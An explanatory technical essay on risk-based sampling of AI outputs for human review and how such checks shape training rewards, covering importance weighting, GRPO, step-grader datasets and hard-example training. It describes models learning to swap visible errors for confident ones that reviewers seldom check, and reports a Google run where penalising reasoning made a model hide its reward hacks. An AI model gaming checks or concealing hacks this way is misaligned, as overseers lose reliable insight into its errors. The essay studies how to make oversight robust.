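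Dropping the wrong labels stabilised performance. Getting true answers for a random selection of problems did not prevent the collapse, but getting them for the problems where they would change the advantages most worked much better. Identifying those problems requires knowing the true answers in advance, so the practical version of the method trains small classifiers to predict which problems they are. It keeps labels that seem reliable, gets true answers for the most valuable doubtful problems, and drops the rest. With true answers for 20% of the problems, this method did better than using the models' own labels alone and came much closer to the results of training with every true answer.

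This is an extreme case because each model graded itself and the labels covered whole answers instead of segments. A separate autorater would not necessarily cause a collapse, but training could still reinforce any errors it shares with the model.

### Trading one open error for five confident ones

Suppose reviewers check an open error, such as a claim that already sounds doubtful, with a probability of 0.9, and a confident error with a probability of 0.02. The model loses one point for each error they find. A draft with one open error then has an expected penalty of 0.9, while a draft with five confident errors has an expected penalty of only

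$$5 \times 0.02 = 0.1.$$

Training will favour the second draft, although it contains five times as many errors. Training would still favour it if it contained 44 confident errors.

The model doesn't need to know about the risk score or plan anything for this to happen. Drafts differ by chance, and training makes the ones with lower penalties more common. Keeping the random draw secret doesn't prevent this, because the effect comes from the inclusion probabilities, not from which claims are drawn.

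Making the probabilities of checking high-risk and low-risk claims less extreme reduces the model's incentive to trade high-risk errors for low-risk ones. Under the square-root rule for the report on hospital infections, swapping one high-risk error for three low-risk errors would lower the expected penalty, but swapping it for four would not. When the probability is proportional to risk, the model could swap it for up to 14 low-risk errors and still lower the penalty. If the reviewer checks only the 100 riskiest claims, there is no limit.

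Dividing each penalty by the inclusion probability $\pi$ corrects the averages. When reviewers find an error, the penalty is now 1.11 points if it is open and 50 if it is confident, so the expected penalty is 1 for the draft with one open error and 5 for the draft with five confident errors. But the second draft gets no penalty about 90% of the time and a penalty of 50 or more otherwise. The standard deviation of its penalty is 15.7, compared with 0.3 for the first draft. The team would need about 60 drafts of each kind before the difference between the average penalties was twice its standard error. If confident errors had a 10% chance of being checked, about 11 of each would be enough.

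GRPO can also cancel the weights, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of eight gets a penalty and the rest get none, its advantage is about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 50. If four of the eight answers have one open error each and the other four have five confident errors each, reviewers find none of the 20 confident errors in two thirds of such groups, and training favours the answers that contain them. In the other groups, a penalty of 50 makes the standard deviation so large that most of the advantages shrink.

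Averaged over all groups, the drafts with confident errors have an advantage of about +0.5, so training still moves in the wrong direction even though every weight is correct. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem but allows the rare, very large updates. Capping the size of each update would bring back some of the bias, as weight trimming does for an estimated error rate.

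### Correcting the bias in selected training data

Weighting can also correct for uneven selection when the labels are used to train a grader. *Importance-weighted learning* multiplies each example's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its label, by $1/\pi$. This makes the weighted loss an unbiased estimate of the loss over the whole pool. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues used such weights in 2009 for examples that arrive one at a time, and Farquhar and colleagues extended them to selection from a fixed pool.

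Whether the weights helped depended on the kind of model. In one test, they fitted a straight line to data that did not follow one. The line could not fit every point, so selecting unusual points gave those points too much influence. With the weights, the line was close to the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool. But when they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, the same weights made it slightly worse.

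Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new ones. Selected examples are harder than typical ones, which raises the training loss. The weights remove only the bias from selection.

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation with networks that start simple and can become more complex as labels arrive. These networks overfitted less than the comparison networks, so the weights should have helped if the explanation was right. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss but did not improve the predictions. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights add variance, which offsets the benefit. They also doubt that overfitting can cancel selection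 bias, because they treat overfitting as a form of variance, which can only add to the error.

Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but less and less once the network classified all its training examples correctly. A weight multiplies an example's loss, and an example the network already fits well has almost no loss. Some common training techniques, such as penalising large parameters, restored part of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose how much to use. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a theory of this behaviour. A small replication on artificial data and a standard set of images, *Understand the Effect of Importance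 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect faded.

These results suggest that someone training a large step grader should worry less about the exact weights and more about having labels for every kind of segment. A large grader can fit the labels of both a risky claim and a safe one, whatever their weights. The results don't justify leaving the weights out of penalties in reinforcement learning, where they help determine which of two drafts gets the higher reward. A bigger network will not correct a reward that is higher for the wrong draft. None of these studies tested such penalties.

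### Selective labels for step graders

Lightman and colleagues' dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels from 75,000 solutions. The team wanted to avoid paying people to label obvious mistakes, so it selected *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current grader rated highly even though their final answers were wrong. Because software could check the final answer, the researchers knew that the grader had scored at least one step incorrectly in nearly every such solution. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 95% of the data came from this kind of selection and about 5% from solutions drawn at random.

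To measure the benefit, Lightman and colleagues used their large grader in place of human labellers and trained much smaller graders on its labels. One small grader scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for training, 80% were convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. This selection was about 2.6 times as label-efficient as random labelling. The advantage seemed to shrink when they selected 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, perhaps because the selection had become less varied. The 2.6 figure has not been measured with human labels, which would have cost too much.

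The selection made the data less suitable for other purposes. Lightman and colleagues say that PRM800K alone would be a problematic training set for a model that predicts only whether a whole solution is right, because it contains so many wrong solutions. The error rate in the selected part is also a biased estimate of how often the original model made mistakes. Solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning had no chance of being selected at that stage.

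The team deliberately collected the grader's confident errors, which a risk score based on the grader's own doubts would have missed. It could do this because each problem had a known answer. The report on hospital infections has no answer key, so finding its confident errors requires random checks or other outside evidence.

In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected solutions that the grader was unsure about. Their grader makes several predictions for each step. The software sends a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% certain or the predictions disagree by more than a small threshold. It drops the other solutions from training. Another AI model, QwQ-32B, provided the labels.

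On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched a grader trained on every label while using half as many labels, and it beat random selection by 3.3% with the same number of labels. Those figures come from the best of twelve threshold settings, but most of the others also beat random selection. When applied to more than a million solutions, the method kept about 60% of them.

Dropping the confident cases did not visibly lower the grader's average performance. But if every prediction marks a wrong step as right, the solution may never get a label, so the grader may never learn to catch that error. An average score barely reflects this weakness if such errors are rare in the test. Because the thresholds are fixed, the dropped solutions also have an inclusion probability of zero, which no weight can correct.

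### Whether hard examples teach more

The case for grading risky segments is strongest if the model learns more from them than from other segments. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, measured how often a model solved each problem before training, then trained it with GRPO on a tenth of the problems. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy improved on school mathematics problems.

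| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

With GRPO, a model learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same problem. If all the answers are right, every advantage is zero. For the first three models, the hardest problems produced both right and wrong answers in 30% to 40% of training steps, compared with 4% to 8% for the easiest.

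The two Qwen3 models clearly learned more from hard problems than from easy ones. But the decision whether to select at random depends on the difference between the last two columns, which is under 5 points for the Qwen3 models and about 1 point for the others. The difference was larger on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, at 4 to 15 points, but a tenth of that puzzle's training pool was only about 12 problems. On a harder mathematics test with 15 questions, Qwen3-4B's score improved only when it was trained on the hardest problems, and the increase from 33.3% to 40.0% was one more correct answer.

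Pikus and colleagues also needed the correct answer to every problem to find the hardest ones. A team with a limited labelling budget would have to predict difficulty instead, and would lose some of the benefit when its predictions were wrong.

This explanation implies that problems with mixed results are more useful for training than the hardest ones. In a group of eight answers, a model with a 50% success rate almost always gets some right and some wrong, while a model with a 2% success rate does so only 15% of the time. A very hard problem may therefore be useless for training until the model improves. Pikus and colleagues cite other work that prefers moderately difficult problems for training.

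GRPO can't remove an error that appears in every draft. If all eight drafts of a report on hospital infections give the same wrong infection rate, and reviewers catch it every time, all eight get the same penalty, so the error has no effect on the advantages. The team would have to train the model on the corrected claim directly.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A recent case at Google shows how a penalty can change what people see in a model's output more than what the model does. Many models write out their reasoning before answering. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning.

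*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth.

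Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

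In both this case and the trade between open and confident errors, a model can lower its penalty by making a fault less visible. If a risk score relies on expressions of doubt, penalising the claims it selects could teach a model to remove the doubt without correcting the error. But the Google run did not test selective checking, because its penalty depended on the content of the reasoning and nobody sampled segments by risk. A direct test would train one copy of a model on penalties from risk-based checks and another on penalties from the same number of random checks. People would then grade every segment of both models' new reports.

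### Repairing the training signal

Giving every segment the same minimum chance of being checked lets every kind of error affect training, but that minimum has to be high enough to change which draft training favours. In the example with five confident errors, unweighted penalties would favour the more accurate draft only if each confident error had more than an 18% chance of being checked.

With smaller probabilities, the penalties need weights, so the software must record each segment's inclusion probability when it draws the sample. Penalties vary less if they are based on the difference estimator, which starts from an autorater's verdicts and corrects them with the human checks. If the autorater catches half of the confident errors, the standard deviation falls from 15.7 to about 11. Without the correction, training would favour errors the autorater misses.

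The team should also keep some random verdicts out of training. A weighted estimate from one report measures the model as it was when it wrote that report. Once the model has trained on those verdicts, it may get the same claims right without improving on others, so checking them again would make it look too accurate. Repeatedly using one kind of measurement to choose between models can also make the chosen model look too accurate. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true error rate of 7.2%, and the team checks 100 random claims from each. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 3.5%. A fresh random sample from the chosen version would give an unbiased estimate.

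Finally, the risk score needs updating as the model changes. Suppose training cuts the error rate among high-risk claims from 30% to 3%, but the rate among low-risk claims rises from 2% to 10%. The next report would contain 93 errors instead of 72. Reviewers using the old inclusion probabilities would find about 8 errors instead of 12, so someone counting only the errors found would think the model had improved. The weighted estimate would average 93, and random checks from several reports would show which group had got worse.

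Updating the score can also cause problems. After each round of labels, Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the grader that chose which solutions to label, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the final graders were no better. A team can compare how well the old and new scores predict people's verdicts on randomly chosen segments that weren't used to train either score, and switch only if the new score does better.
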